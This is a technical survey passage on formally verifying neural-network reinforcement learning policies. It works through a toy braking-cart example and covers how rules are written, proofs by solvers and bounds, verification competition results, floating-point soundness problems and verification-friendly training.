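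Eliyahu and colleagues also tested Pensieve, which chooses the picture quality for each few seconds of a streamed video. Pensieve's input includes the number of segments left, so no state repeats and there are no loops to find. They therefore required the policy to satisfy each rule within a fixed number of steps. They found no run in which Pensieve kept choosing too high a quality when the connection was poor. But they did find runs in which it stayed at the lowest quality when the connection was good, at every length they tried from 2 to 8 steps. They suspect that training penalised interruptions so heavily that the policy became too cautious.

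These results apply to modified versions of the systems. For example, Eliyahu and colleagues replaced Aurora's activation functions with ReLUs, which their verifier could handle, and retrained the policy.

### From single states to broad ranges

whiRL's rules for Aurora cover narrow bands of conditions, such as a latency between 1.00 and 1.01 times the minimum. Eliyahu and colleagues call this choice of constants "fairly ad hoc". Many other checks start from a single state and ask whether small changes to it would alter the action. At 5 m and 2 m/s, for instance, the cart still brakes if its distance sensor is wrong by 0.2 m. That check reveals nothing about the decision at 8 m and 3 m/s, and someone has to choose every state worth checking and know the right action for it.

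Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, avoid the need to know the right action by comparing the policy with itself. Their *symbolic* rules have the form

for every state x in X and every allowed change s: f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ t

where X is a broad range of states, f compares the two actions and t is a tolerance. They study two kinds of rule:

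- *Robustness*: every input may change by up to ε in either direction, and f is |π(x) − π(x + s)|. Small measurement errors must not cause large changes in the action.
- *Monotonicity*: one input rises by up to ε while the others stay fixed. If the action should not fall in response, f is π(x) − π(x + s).

The cart satisfies a monotonicity rule everywhere, because at any given distance a higher speed never changes its action from braking to coasting. Robustness is a poor requirement for it, because at 2 m/s a tiny change in distance across 5.5 m changes the action. Any policy with only two actions has such a point if its action changes with distance. Robustness makes more sense when there are many ordered actions and the tolerance allows small steps between them.

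VNN-LIB 2.0 lets users write such a rule by declaring the network twice and marking the second copy "equal-to" the first. Roy and colleagues note that the solver can then reuse its results about one copy for the other.

#### Three networking policies

Zangooei and colleagues' tool, diffRL, lists every pair of actions that would break a rule, such as choosing 1440p video before the input changes and 240p after. It then sends the solvers a separate query for each pair. The rule holds only if every pair is impossible. The researchers allowed inputs to change by 0.01 and gave each solver 10 minutes per query.

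| | Pensieve | CMARS | Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | video quality | sharing radio capacity among groups of users | sending rate |
| Inputs | 25 | 19 | 9 |
| Actions | 6 quality levels | 15 or 30 allocation levels | any change in rate |
| Monotonicity rules | faster downloads or a fuller buffer must not lower the quality | more demand from other groups must not raise a group's share; a worse signal must not lower it | better delivery or lower delay must not turn an increase into a decrease |
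| Violation | a change of at least 3 levels | a change of at least 8 levels out of 15, or 16 out of 30 | a clear reversal of direction |

The tolerances are generous enough that a Pensieve policy could pass while lowering video quality by two levels whenever downloads became slightly faster. Several such drops could also add up over a larger change in speed, so passing does not prove that the policy is monotonic over the whole range.

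Even so, none of the four CMARS policies satisfied any of the three rules. For the two-layer policy with 30 levels, the solvers proved 208 of the 210 robustness queries safe, but the other two produced counterexamples, so the policy breaks the robustness rule. In one counterexample for this policy, when the network was almost idle, changing the inputs by 0.001 raised the allocation from 3 units to 29. The counterexamples to the two monotonicity rules were also unusual cases, which Zangooei and colleagues think were under-represented in training.

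Smaller networks were easier to check. Two Pensieve policies earned nearly the same reward during training, but the one with 27,142 parameters left about 45% fewer queries unresolved than the one with 103,174. For CMARS with 15 levels, the solvers found violations in 14 of 56 robustness queries for the two-layer policy and in at least 41 for the three-layer policy. The CMARS comparison is between individual trained policies, so chance differences in training could also explain the gap.

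No solver was best in every case. On about 60% of the resolved queries for the larger Pensieve policy, only one of the two solvers reached an answer, while the other ran out of time. Some rules that held for a pair of actions early in training failed after more training. A proof therefore applies to one set of weights, and any further training requires a new proof.

When Zangooei and colleagues limited each of Aurora's inputs to the middle 70% of its range, all three solvers proved all three rules. Over the full ranges, one solver found violations of all three and the others ran out of time. The "70% coverage" applies to each of the nine inputs separately, so the proofs cover 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of the full space, and they leave out the extremes, where violations seem most likely. This is still far more than a check around one state covers. If every input ran from 0 to 1, a neighbourhood of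 ±0.01 around a state would cover less than 10⁻¹⁵ of the space.

### Choosing the operating region

The range X should be based on where the policy will be used rather than where a solver succeeds. A natural starting point is the range of values each sensor can report in service. For the cart, this includes 3 m/s if the cart can ever move that fast, even though training did not include that speed. The next step is to add any known relations between the inputs. In Pensieve, for example, download time and network speed depend on each other, so a box that lets both vary freely contains combinations that cannot occur.

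Zangooei and colleagues point out that including impossible states does not weaken a proof, because the rule still holds for all the real ones. It can produce spurious counterexamples, which an engineer can remove by tightening the region. Each exclusion needs a reason that does not depend on the policy having failed there. Otherwise the engineer could keep excluding states where the policy fails until the check passed.

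A whole-run rule also needs to be limited to starting states that leave the cart enough room to stop. No policy could satisfy "never crash" from 4 m at 3 m/s, because the cart can't stop in time. The cart's policy breaks even the limited rule, since it crashes from 11 m at 3 m/s, where it had room to stop.

#### Aviation guidance

European aviation guidance makes the operating region a central part of the evidence. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) explains that EASA's approach relies on a concept of operations, an operational domain, and an operational design domain for the machine-learning component. The operational design domain is the closest to X. EASA suggests that authorities ask where the boundaries of the intended domain lie, what the system should not be used for, and whether the evidence covers abnormal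 and edge cases as well as normal ones.

Turning these concepts into ranges of inputs is largely up to the developer. EASA gives no further guidance on defining them, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from researchers at the German Aerospace Center, proposes a method.

The regulatory position on reinforcement learning is still unsettled in 2026. The proposed European rules leave it out, and the guidance that covers it is still a draft. EASA took comments on the draft, which also covers systems that operate with no human present, until 12 August.

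SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards organisations, are jointly writing an aviation standard for machine learning, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gives June 2026 as the target publication date. The standard initially focuses on supervised learning from a fixed dataset. EUROCAE lists a separate draft report, due in June 2027, on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. Someone certifying a reinforcement learning policy therefore has draft guidance but no settled standard.

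### How a rule can mislead

A query describes the failure, so it is easy to write backwards. Marzari and colleagues define the postcondition as the set of unsafe outputs, but in their example of a robot facing an obstacle, they write the condition for turning away, which is the safe action. Taken literally, this condition would make the check report a violation whenever the robot behaved correctly. Zangooei and colleagues reverse the subtraction in their general formula for an action that should not fall, though the action pairs they list for Pensieve are in the right order.

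If the last line of the cart query were "score > 0", the solver would return a state in which the cart brakes, and running the policy there would reveal the mistake. But if the cart never braked, the same query would be unsatisfiable and the policy would appear to pass. A good precaution is to try each query on a policy that clearly breaks the rule. A certificate should also print the exact rule beside each verdict. Eliyahu and colleagues report that the first rule held for DeepRM, a policy that schedules computing jobs, but the rule they then describe is the second.

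A rule can also be *vacuous*, meaning it holds for a reason unrelated to good behaviour. If someone mistypes the limits as a distance of at least 3 m and at most 1 m, no state qualifies, so the solver reports success. Removing the output condition exposes this error, because the solver should then find a state easily but finds none.

Zangooei and colleagues note that a policy can also pass trivially by always taking the same action, which satisfies both robustness and monotonicity. A cart that always brakes would pass every cart rule so far, but starting 11 m from the wall at 2 m/s, it would stop 8 m short. Adding a rule that sometimes requires the opposite action, such as "at 1 m/s and more than 5 m away, coast", excludes this policy. The two whiRL rules for Pensieve do this by penalising recklessness in one and excessive caution in the other.

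Some rules cover too few states. For example, checking the cart over the middle 70% of its speed range, as in the Aurora study, would cover 0.45 to 2.55 m/s. This leaves out 3 m/s, the only speed at which the cart crashes from a state where it could have stopped. Comparing the precondition with the full operating region, and widening the precondition until the verdict changes, can detect this error. Reporting the share of the whole region covered, instead of the share of each input, also helps.

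A policy can obey a rule at every step and still cause the harm the rule was meant to prevent. In the run that starts 11 m from the wall at 3 m/s, the cart always obeys the rule "with the wall 1 to 3 m away and the speed 2 to 3 m/s, brake", but it still crashes. The rule almost always applies too late, because the only state it covers from which the cart can still stop is 3 m from the wall at 2 m/s. A run that obeys the rule and ends in a crash shows that the rule is too weak.

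Working backwards from the harm gives a better rule. A cart at 3 m/s needs 6 m to stop, and coasting for one more second covers another 3 m, so it must brake whenever it is less than 9 m away. The policy starts braking only below 7.5 m, and checking this rule on a single decision finds the mistake at 8 m. The rule is still about one decision, but deriving it required knowing how the cart moves.

Some preconditions are impossible to write. If the cart saw the wall through a camera, "1 to 3 m away" would mean every image the camera could produce at those distances, in any light and against any background, and nobody can express that set as limits on pixels. Eliyahu and colleagues chose networking policies partly because experts had designed the inputs and each number had a clear meaning. The meaning of the inputs matters more than their number. DeepRM's input is also laid out as an image, but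 its cells represent computing resources and waiting jobs, so the researchers could write rules such as "when everything is in use, schedule nothing".

Rules for policies that take camera images as input often cover only small pixel changes around a few photographs. The precondition then lists pictures and brightness limits, although the requirement is about distances. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows a query to combine several networks, so one could add a network that generates the camera image from the distance and speed and passes it to the policy. The precondition could then give distances in metres, but the proof would cover only the images that this network can generate.

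## Proving a single decision over a region of states

Under the cart rule, the cart must brake at distances from 1 to 3 m and speeds from 2 to 3 m/s. Testing cannot prove that the policy obeys this rule, because the region contains infinitely many states. Verifiers can instead search exhaustively for a state that breaks the rule, so that finding none proves the rule holds. They can also calculate bounds on the network's output over the whole region at once. The best current tools combine the two strategies.

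### Searching for a violation

A ReLU is *active* when its input is positive and passes through unchanged, and *inactive* when its output is 0. Once a solver knows which ReLUs are active, the rest of the network is an ordinary linear formula. For the cart there are only three possibilities:

| Value of u | Active ReLUs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | neither | −0.5 |
| 0 to 1 | the first | u − 0.5 |
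| 1 or more | both | u/2 |

Under the stricter rule, a cart moving at 3 m/s must brake whenever it is less than 9 m from the wall. To find a violation, a solver looks for a distance below 9 m at which the score is 0 or less. At this speed, u equals 8 − d. If both ReLUs are active, the score is at least 0.5, so this case contains no violation. If only the first is active, the score is 0 or less from 7.5 to 8 m. If neither is active, which is the case at every distance from 8 m up, the score is −0.5. The solver can therefore return 8 m, the distance at which the policy made the decision that led to the crash.

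Under the original rule both ReLUs are always active, so the solver has only one case to check. It finds no violation in that case, which proves the rule.

Each case is a *linear program*, a set of linear inequalities that standard algorithms can solve quickly, but the number of cases can double with every ReLU. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, searches these cases much more selectively. It is an SMT solver, which combines logical search with reasoning about arithmetic. It starts from a candidate solution in which some ReLUs may have the wrong output, and repairs them one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only when repeated repairs fail.

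*Mixed-integer programming* gives the same search to a general-purpose optimiser. Suppose a ReLU has input x and output y, and x is known to lie between l and h, with l negative and h positive. The encoding adds a switch δ that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ hδ,  y ≤ x − l(1 − δ)

These inequalities force y to equal x when δ is 1 and to equal 0 when δ is 0. The optimiser searches for values of the inputs and switches that break the rule.

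### Why no method is always fast

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. A method that was fast on every network would therefore give fast methods for every problem in NP, including many for which researchers have sought one for decades without success.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set called SAT ReLU, which turns logic puzzles known as 3-SAT into networks. The task in a 3-SAT puzzle is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. For the clause "a or b or not c", with 1 for true and 0 for false, a neuron that computes ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Further neurons can check that every input is exactly 0 or 1, since x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 at those two values and positive between them.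 The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input passes all the checks, so a verifier that always answered quickly would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

This is a worst-case result, and many real networks are much easier to check. The difficulty depends mostly on the number of *unstable* ReLUs, which are active in some states of the region and inactive in others. The cart rule has none. Widening the region usually makes more ReLUs unstable, which is one reason broad rules take longer to check than narrow ones.

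How hard a rule is to prove also depends on how the network is written. Another test set, Relusplitter, contains networks rewritten to compute the same functions with more unstable ReLUs, which makes the same rules harder to prove. A timeout is therefore not evidence that a policy behaves well or badly.

### Interval bounds and the three verdicts

The cheapest way to limit the output is to pass a range of values through the network instead of a single value. For the cart rule, the calculation goes like this:

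1. The smallest u is 2×2 − 3 + 2 = 3, and the largest is 2×3 − 1 + 2 = 7.
2. ReLU(u) is therefore between 3 and 7, and ReLU(u − 1) is between 2 and 6.
3. The score is at least 3 − 0.5×6 − 0.5 = −0.5 and at most 7 − 0.5×2 − 0.5 = 5.5.

The true range is 1.5 to 3.5. The interval calculation gives a wider range because its lowest score combines the first ReLU at its smallest with the second at its largest. That would require u to be 3 and 7 at the same time.

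The calculated range contains every possible output, so comparing it with the forbidden outputs gives one of three verdicts. The rule is *proved* if the range avoids the forbidden set. It is *violated* if the range lies wholly inside the forbidden set, because then every state in the region breaks the rule. In all other cases the result is *undecided*. For the cart, the forbidden scores are those of 0 or less:

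| States | Calculated score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 m, 2–3 m/s | 0.5 to 5 | proved |
| 8–8.9 m, 3 m/s | −0.5 | violated |
| 1–3 m, 2–3 m/s | −0.5 to 5.5 | undecided |
| 7–8.9 m, 3 m/s | −0.5 to 0.5 | undecided |

The last two rows show why "undecided" should be a separate verdict. The cart brakes in every state in the third row, but in the fourth row it coasts from 7.5 m onwards. Marzari and colleagues define only the "violated" verdict for this kind of method, and say that a policy violates its rule if and only if the whole calculated range is forbidden. Taken literally, this means the policy in the fourth row would pass.

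### Branch and bound

When a result is undecided, a verifier can split the region and try again on the parts, where the ranges are narrower. This is *branch and bound*. Splitting the cart's region at 2 m settles the nearer half. In the farther half, the lowest calculated score is exactly 0, which is not enough because the cart brakes only when the score is positive. Splitting that half at 2.5 m/s completes the proof:

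| Distance | Speed | Calculated score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 m | 2–3 m/s | 0.5 to 5 | proved |
| 2–3 m | 2–2.5 m/s | 0.5 to 3.5 | proved |
| 2–3 m | 2.5–3 m/s | 1 to 4 | proved |

The three boxes cover the whole region, so the rule holds everywhere in it. Tools usually also run the network on some individual states, since a single failure disproves the rule.

Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them. But halving every input range turns one region into 2ⁿ boxes for n inputs, which is more than 33 million for the 25 inputs of Pensieve, the video policy. For networks with many inputs, tools often split unstable ReLUs instead, treating each one's active and inactive cases separately. Once every unstable ReLU has been split, each remaining case is linear and a solver can solve it exactly. The method is complete in principle, but it may need an exponential number of cases.

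### Linear relaxation

Interval bounds are loose because they discard the relationships between neurons. *Linear relaxation* keeps them by carrying formulas through the network. Over the cart rule's region both ReLUs are active, so the formula stays exact:

score = v − d/2 + 1

The lowest value is 1.5, at 3 m and 2 m/s, and the highest is 3.5, at 1 m and 3 m/s. This proves the rule without any splitting.

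An unstable ReLU has a bend in it, so the method encloses it between two straight lines. If its input x lies between l and h, with l negative and h positive, then

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ h(x − l)/(h − l)

for any α from 0 to 1. Suppose one wants to prove that the cart brakes at 2 m/s at every distance from 4 to 5.4 m. Here u runs from 0.6 to 2. The first ReLU is active, but the input to the second, u − 1, runs from −0.4 to 1. The upper line gives ReLU(u − 1) ≤ (u − 0.6)/1.4, and so

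score ≥ u − (u − 0.6)/2.8 − 0.5

The right-hand side increases with u, so its minimum is 0.1, at u = 0.6. Because this is positive, the cart brakes in every state in the region. Interval bounds would have given a lower limit of −0.4, which would not have proved this.

CROWN, a method from 2018, applies this idea to large networks. Starting from the output, it substitutes the lines layer by layer until it has a formula in terms of the network's inputs. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes α to tighten the result, and β-CROWN adds the ReLU splits from branch and bound. The tool α,β-CROWN combines them and runs many subproblems in parallel on a graphics processor.

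Marzari and colleagues compared verifiers on policies for several control tasks. Many performed similarly on a rule from ACAS Xu, a standard aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. On the reinforcement learning tasks, tools based on bounds outperformed exact solvers as the number of checks grew. Exact solvers remain useful for debugging because they return concrete counterexamples.

### Finding every violating state

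A counterexample proves that a policy fails somewhere but does not show how widespread the failure is. For the rule that the cart must brake below 9 m at 3 m/s, the full set of failures is every distance from 7.5 m up to 9 m. Researchers call such a set the *preimage* of the forbidden outputs. Engineers can use it to collect more training data where the policy fails, to override the policy there, or to estimate how often it will fail in service.

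Computing the exact preimage is #P-hard. #P is a class of problems that involve counting solutions, which is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist. Exact methods divide the preimage into flat-sided pieces, and larger networks can produce so many pieces that the computer runs out of memory.

Marzari and colleagues compare the exact method with three approximate ones. PREMAP calculates bounds, while ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe use sampling and give probabilistic guarantees. Coverage is the share of the violating region that a method finds.

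| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS (aircraft collision avoidance) | exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| CartPole | PREMAP | 75.5% | 0% | 32.37 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 76.47% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 85.42 s |
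| | ε-ProVe | 76.51% | 0.5% | 12.2 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 75.63% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubin's rejoin (joining an aircraft formation) | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656.47 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260.23 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

Giving up about a tenth of the coverage on VCAS cut the time from an hour and three quarters to seconds or less. The advantage of sampling over PREMAP varies a lot, though, and on LunarLander RF-ProVe was only modestly faster. Marzari and his co-workers developed both sampling methods, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

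These maps are good for finding problems but dangerous as safety certificates. At 75% coverage, a quarter of the violating region lies outside the map, so an engineer would be wrong to treat everything outside it as safe. A certificate needs an over-approximation, which is a region proved to contain every violating state, so that all states outside it obey the rule. Marzari and colleagues mention one such method but report that it still scales poorly to large policies.

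### The verification competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. Each *instance* consists of a network, a rule and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points, no answer earns 0, and an incorrect answer loses 150. For each set of instances, called a benchmark, the organisers rescale the points so that the best tool gets 100.

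Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report results for seven tools on 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks, containing 3,373 instances. The maximum score therefore rose from 1,600 to 2,400. These were the six best tools in 2026:

| Tool | 2025 score | 2026 score | Solved in 2026 | Incorrect in 2026 |
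|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |

α,β-CROWN won in both years and solved about 94% of the main instances in 2026. The surprise was Vibecheck, a new tool that its developers created in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. It came a close second. At the other extreme, a deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple tries a quick attack, then linear relaxation without any splitting. It still solved 46% of the instances, so a large part of the competition is now fairly easy.

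Verification tools now work well on small control networks. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. In earlier work, some of those instances took days or never finished. Three tools solved all 12 instances of the cersyve benchmark, which combines policies with models of how their environments respond. Those instances have two to six state variables.

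The LinearizeNN benchmark is especially relevant to policies that use cameras. It joins an aircraft-taxiing controller to a network that generates the runway image, so the verifier can work with four inputs, including the aircraft's sideways position and heading error, instead of thousands of pixels. Nine tools solved all 60 instances.

Larger image networks remain harder to verify, but size alone does not predict difficulty well. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 rules for an image classifier with 138 million parameters but left 23 of 200 instances unsolved for a classifier with 3.6 million parameters. On a traffic-sign benchmark of 45 instances, it found 36 violations, and no tool proved any rule.

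### When a "proved" verdict is false

Most verifiers ignore the rounding in the deployed network. The verifier may also round incorrectly or contain bugs. Any of these problems can make a "proved" verdict false.

#### Rounding in the deployed network

In rounded arithmetic, the order of additions can change the result. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because the computer cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 exactly. Reordered as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, the same sum gives 1. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together.

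*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used such differences to find inputs for which two verifiers' proofs were wrong. *No Soundness in the Real World* constructed networks whose behaviour changes with the precision or order of the arithmetic. Each of the ten verifier configurations it tested missed this hidden behaviour in at least two of the networks. One network's accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11% when it processed ten images at a time instead of one, on the same type of processor and with the same software.

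Those networks were deliberately built to cause failures. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) also examined ordinary networks. A *Lipschitz constant* L limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. If the winning class leads every other class by more than L × ε, no input change of size ε can change which class wins. This check takes milliseconds, but the standard version assumes exact arithmetic.

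On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for tiny changes, between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search at the sizes people normally test found none for any test image. Murray also altered the weights to amplify rounding errors. One altered model was 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% for the original, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. For an altered model trained on harder images, at least 370 certificates (7.9%) were false. The exact-arithmetic check could not distinguish the altered models from the originals.

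If a policy comes from a trusted source, a proof with a large margin is probably safe from rounding errors. The cart rule has a margin of 1.5, while rounding changes the score by around a millionth at most. A proof for a region that extends to a braking threshold has no such margin. If the policy's weights come from an untrusted source, the certifier needs a proven limit on the rounding error. Murray's method calculates this limit and adds it to the required margin. Most of the models lost few certificates as a result. The method's mathematical theory has a machine-checked proof, but the program that applies it has not been verified in this way.

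One could instead verify the network's actual code, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that this is still difficult for general-purpose software verifiers. In their basic configurations, ESBMC gave correct answers on 162 of 912 tasks and ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC answered 371 correctly but raised 121 false alarms. PeSCo declared 10 faulty programs correct, which is more dangerous than a false alarm.

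#### Bugs and disputed counterexamples

The competition also reveals some of the errors in verifiers. The organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation if the tool that reported it supplies a valid counterexample. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if no other tool finds the violation.

Some benchmarks include problems with known answers, so that a verifier's errors can be detected. SAT ReLU contains 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without, and SoundnessBench contains violations that ordinary attacks rarely find. In 2026, α,β-CROWN's only incorrect result was on SoundnessBench, as were eight of NeuralSAT's. The published error counts combine false proofs, which can lead someone to deploy an unsafe policy, with claimed violations that lacked a valid counterexample, which waste time. Most of the 955 errors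 by a new tool called Agate were probably of the second kind, caused by a bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

Rounding also complicates the judging. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that broke a rule on one machine but not on another. Accepting counterexamples that missed breaking the rule by up to 10⁻⁶ increased the number of results counted as incorrect from 62 to 495. Some of the additional results may have been correct proofs, because this tolerance can admit counterexamples that don't break the original rule.

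Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter procedure for 2026. The input must satisfy the rule's conditions exactly, and the organisers recompute the output with fixed software. If the output misses the forbidden set by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the near miss cannot overturn another tool's proof.

The organisers eventually want tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check. The certifier would then have to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier. Until that is routine, a sensible precaution is to run two independently written verifiers and to search for counterexamples on the deployed software and hardware.

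### Training policies that are easier to verify

Developers can also train a policy to be easier to verify. *Adversarial training*, the usual way to make a policy robust, exposes it to individual disturbances chosen to make it perform badly. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) proposes training it on whole sets of disturbed inputs instead.

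They represent each set as a *zonotope*, which has a centre c and a matrix G of directions:

{ c + Gβ : every entry of β is between −1 and 1 }

For the cart rule, the distance is 2 + β₁ and the speed is 2.5 + 0.5β₂, so u is 5 − β₁ + β₂. Since both ReLUs are active, the score is 2.5 − 0.5β₁ + 0.5β₂, which lies between 1.5 and 3.5. A zonotope retains the shared β values, so it avoids the error that made the interval bounds too wide.

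During training, the method considers every disturbance up to a chosen size around each observed state and calculates a set that contains all the resulting actions. It then moves the centre of this set towards actions with a higher expected return, as ordinary training would, and adds a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the set's width. A policy trained this way reacts less to small disturbances, and its calculated sets stay smaller, which makes proofs easier.

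Wendl and colleagues tested small policies, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, on tasks such as balancing a pendulum and flying a simulated quadrotor. They could verify the new policies for disturbances up to nine times larger than they could for policies trained with the other methods. The ninefold figure comes from closed-loop checks, so it is not evidence of the same gain for single-decision checks.

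Verification also became faster. On a navigation task, verification time fell from 423 seconds for a normally trained policy to 2 seconds for the new one with CORA, and from 130 to 21 seconds with CROWN-Reach. Two other tools could verify only the new policy, and one of them, NNV, took more than half an hour. Adversarial training improved resistance to the attacks used in training, but it did not improve the guaranteed worst-case return compared with ordinary training.

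However, the new policies were more cautious. One version of the quadrotor policy reached its goal more slowly, and with little or no disturbance it could do worse than a normally trained policy. Training took roughly two to five times as long as usual, depending on the version. Wendl and colleagues also trained a policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, but the available tools could not verify a system that complex, so they could report only how well the policy withstood random noise and deliberate attacks.

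## Proving that whole runs stay safe

The cart obeys its braking rule in every state the rule covers, but it still crashes when it starts 11 m from the wall at 3 m/s. When the rule first applies in that run, the cart is 2 m from the wall, moving at 2 m/s, and needs 3 m to stop.

Ruling out such a crash requires a closed-loop check, which determines whether any run leads from a set of start states to a set of unsafe states. The check needs both sets, the policy, and a model of the environment's dynamics. A verifier can search forwards from the start states or backwards from the unsafe states.

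### Following the states forwards

*Forward reachability* moves a whole set of states through time:

1. Take a set that contains every state the system could be in now.
2. Calculate bounds on the policy's output over that set.
3. Apply the dynamics, which gives a set that contains every possible next state.
4. Check whether the new set overlaps the unsafe set, then repeat from there.

Suppose the cart starts at 2 m/s, anywhere from 10 to 11 m from the wall. After coasting for three seconds, it is 4 to 5 m away. Wherever it is in that range, it brakes, and two seconds later it has stopped 1 to 2 m from the wall. This calculation covers every starting distance from 10 to 11 m, so it proves that infinitely many runs are safe.

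Extending the start set to 12 m causes problems. The table compares the exact sets with those from a simple method that stores one range each for distance and speed.

| Second | Exact set | Simple method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10–12 m at 2 m/s | the same |
| 3 | 4–6 m at 2 m/s | the same |
| 4 | 2–3.5 m at 1 m/s, or 3.5–4 m at 2 m/s | 2–4 m at 1 or 2 m/s |
| 5 | 1–2.5 m stopped, or 1.5–2 m at 1 m/s | 0–3 m at 0 or 1 m/s |
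| 6 | 0.5–2.5 m, stopped | −1 to 3 m, stopped |

After three seconds, the set contains distances on both sides of the 5.5 m braking threshold, so some carts brake and others coast. A second later, the carts still moving at 2 m/s are all at least 3.5 m away. The simple method doesn't track which speeds go with which distances. Its set therefore includes a cart at 2 m and 2 m/s, which would crash, so the method cannot prove that the real carts are safe.

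Splitting the start set at 11.5 m solves the problem, because all the carts in each part then make the same decisions. Zonotopes and similar shapes also help, because they can represent relationships between variables. In more complicated systems, the sets usually remain somewhat too large, and each step starts from the oversized set produced by the previous one. Marzari and colleagues note that the results therefore become more conservative as the time horizon grows. A forward proof normally covers only the steps the verifier has computed.

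### What current tools can prove

Developers of these tools compare them each year in a friendly competition called ARCH-COMP, which has a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools on 12 benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers the same four tools and a fifth, NNV. The four returning tools reached essentially the same verdicts in 2026 as in 2025, though JuliaReach became much faster on several benchmarks.

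The controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. Many of them imitate conventional controllers. Sasaki and colleagues mention reinforcement learning as the training method for only two benchmarks, spacecraft docking and robot navigation. These are some of the 2026 results, with the time each tool took to complete a proof:

| Benchmark | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
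|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: keep a safe distance | 5 s | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor: reach and hold an altitude | 5 s | 33 s | 58 min | no proof |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Navigation, set-based training | 6 s | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Spacecraft docking: obey a speed limit | 40 s | no proof | not reported | no proof |

Splitting can take a lot of computation. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach divided the start set into 1,024 parts to complete its proof, while JuliaReach succeeded only with a start set a hundredth as wide in each of six variables. On the navigation task, training on sets of disturbed inputs made the policy far easier to verify, which is consistent with the earlier results of Wendl and colleagues.

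No tool proved the docking rule for the full start set. Simulated runs looked stable, but the set CORA calculated grew extremely fast over the 40 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues blame the rule, which is non-linear because it compares the spacecraft's speed with its distance from the target, and both are square roots of sums of squares. The start set also leaves little room for error, since in one corner of it the spacecraft begins within 2% of its limit. JuliaReach proved the rule after its team halved the range of starting velocities.

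CartPole was difficult because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run contains 500 decisions, and each one can enlarge the calculated set. CORA completed a proof only after its developers cut each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, leaving less than 3% of the original start set.

### Working backwards from a crash

*Backward reachability* starts with the unsafe states and finds the states that could have led to them. At 3 m/s, a crash is certain from any distance below 6 m, and coasting for one second from less than 9 m leads into that range. The policy coasts only from 7.5 m upwards, so one second earlier the dangerous distances are those from 7.5 m up to 9 m. Another second earlier they are those from 10.5 m up to 12 m, then from 13.5 m up to 15 m, and so on. At 3 m/s, half of all distances beyond 7.5 m therefore lead to a crash, including 11 m.

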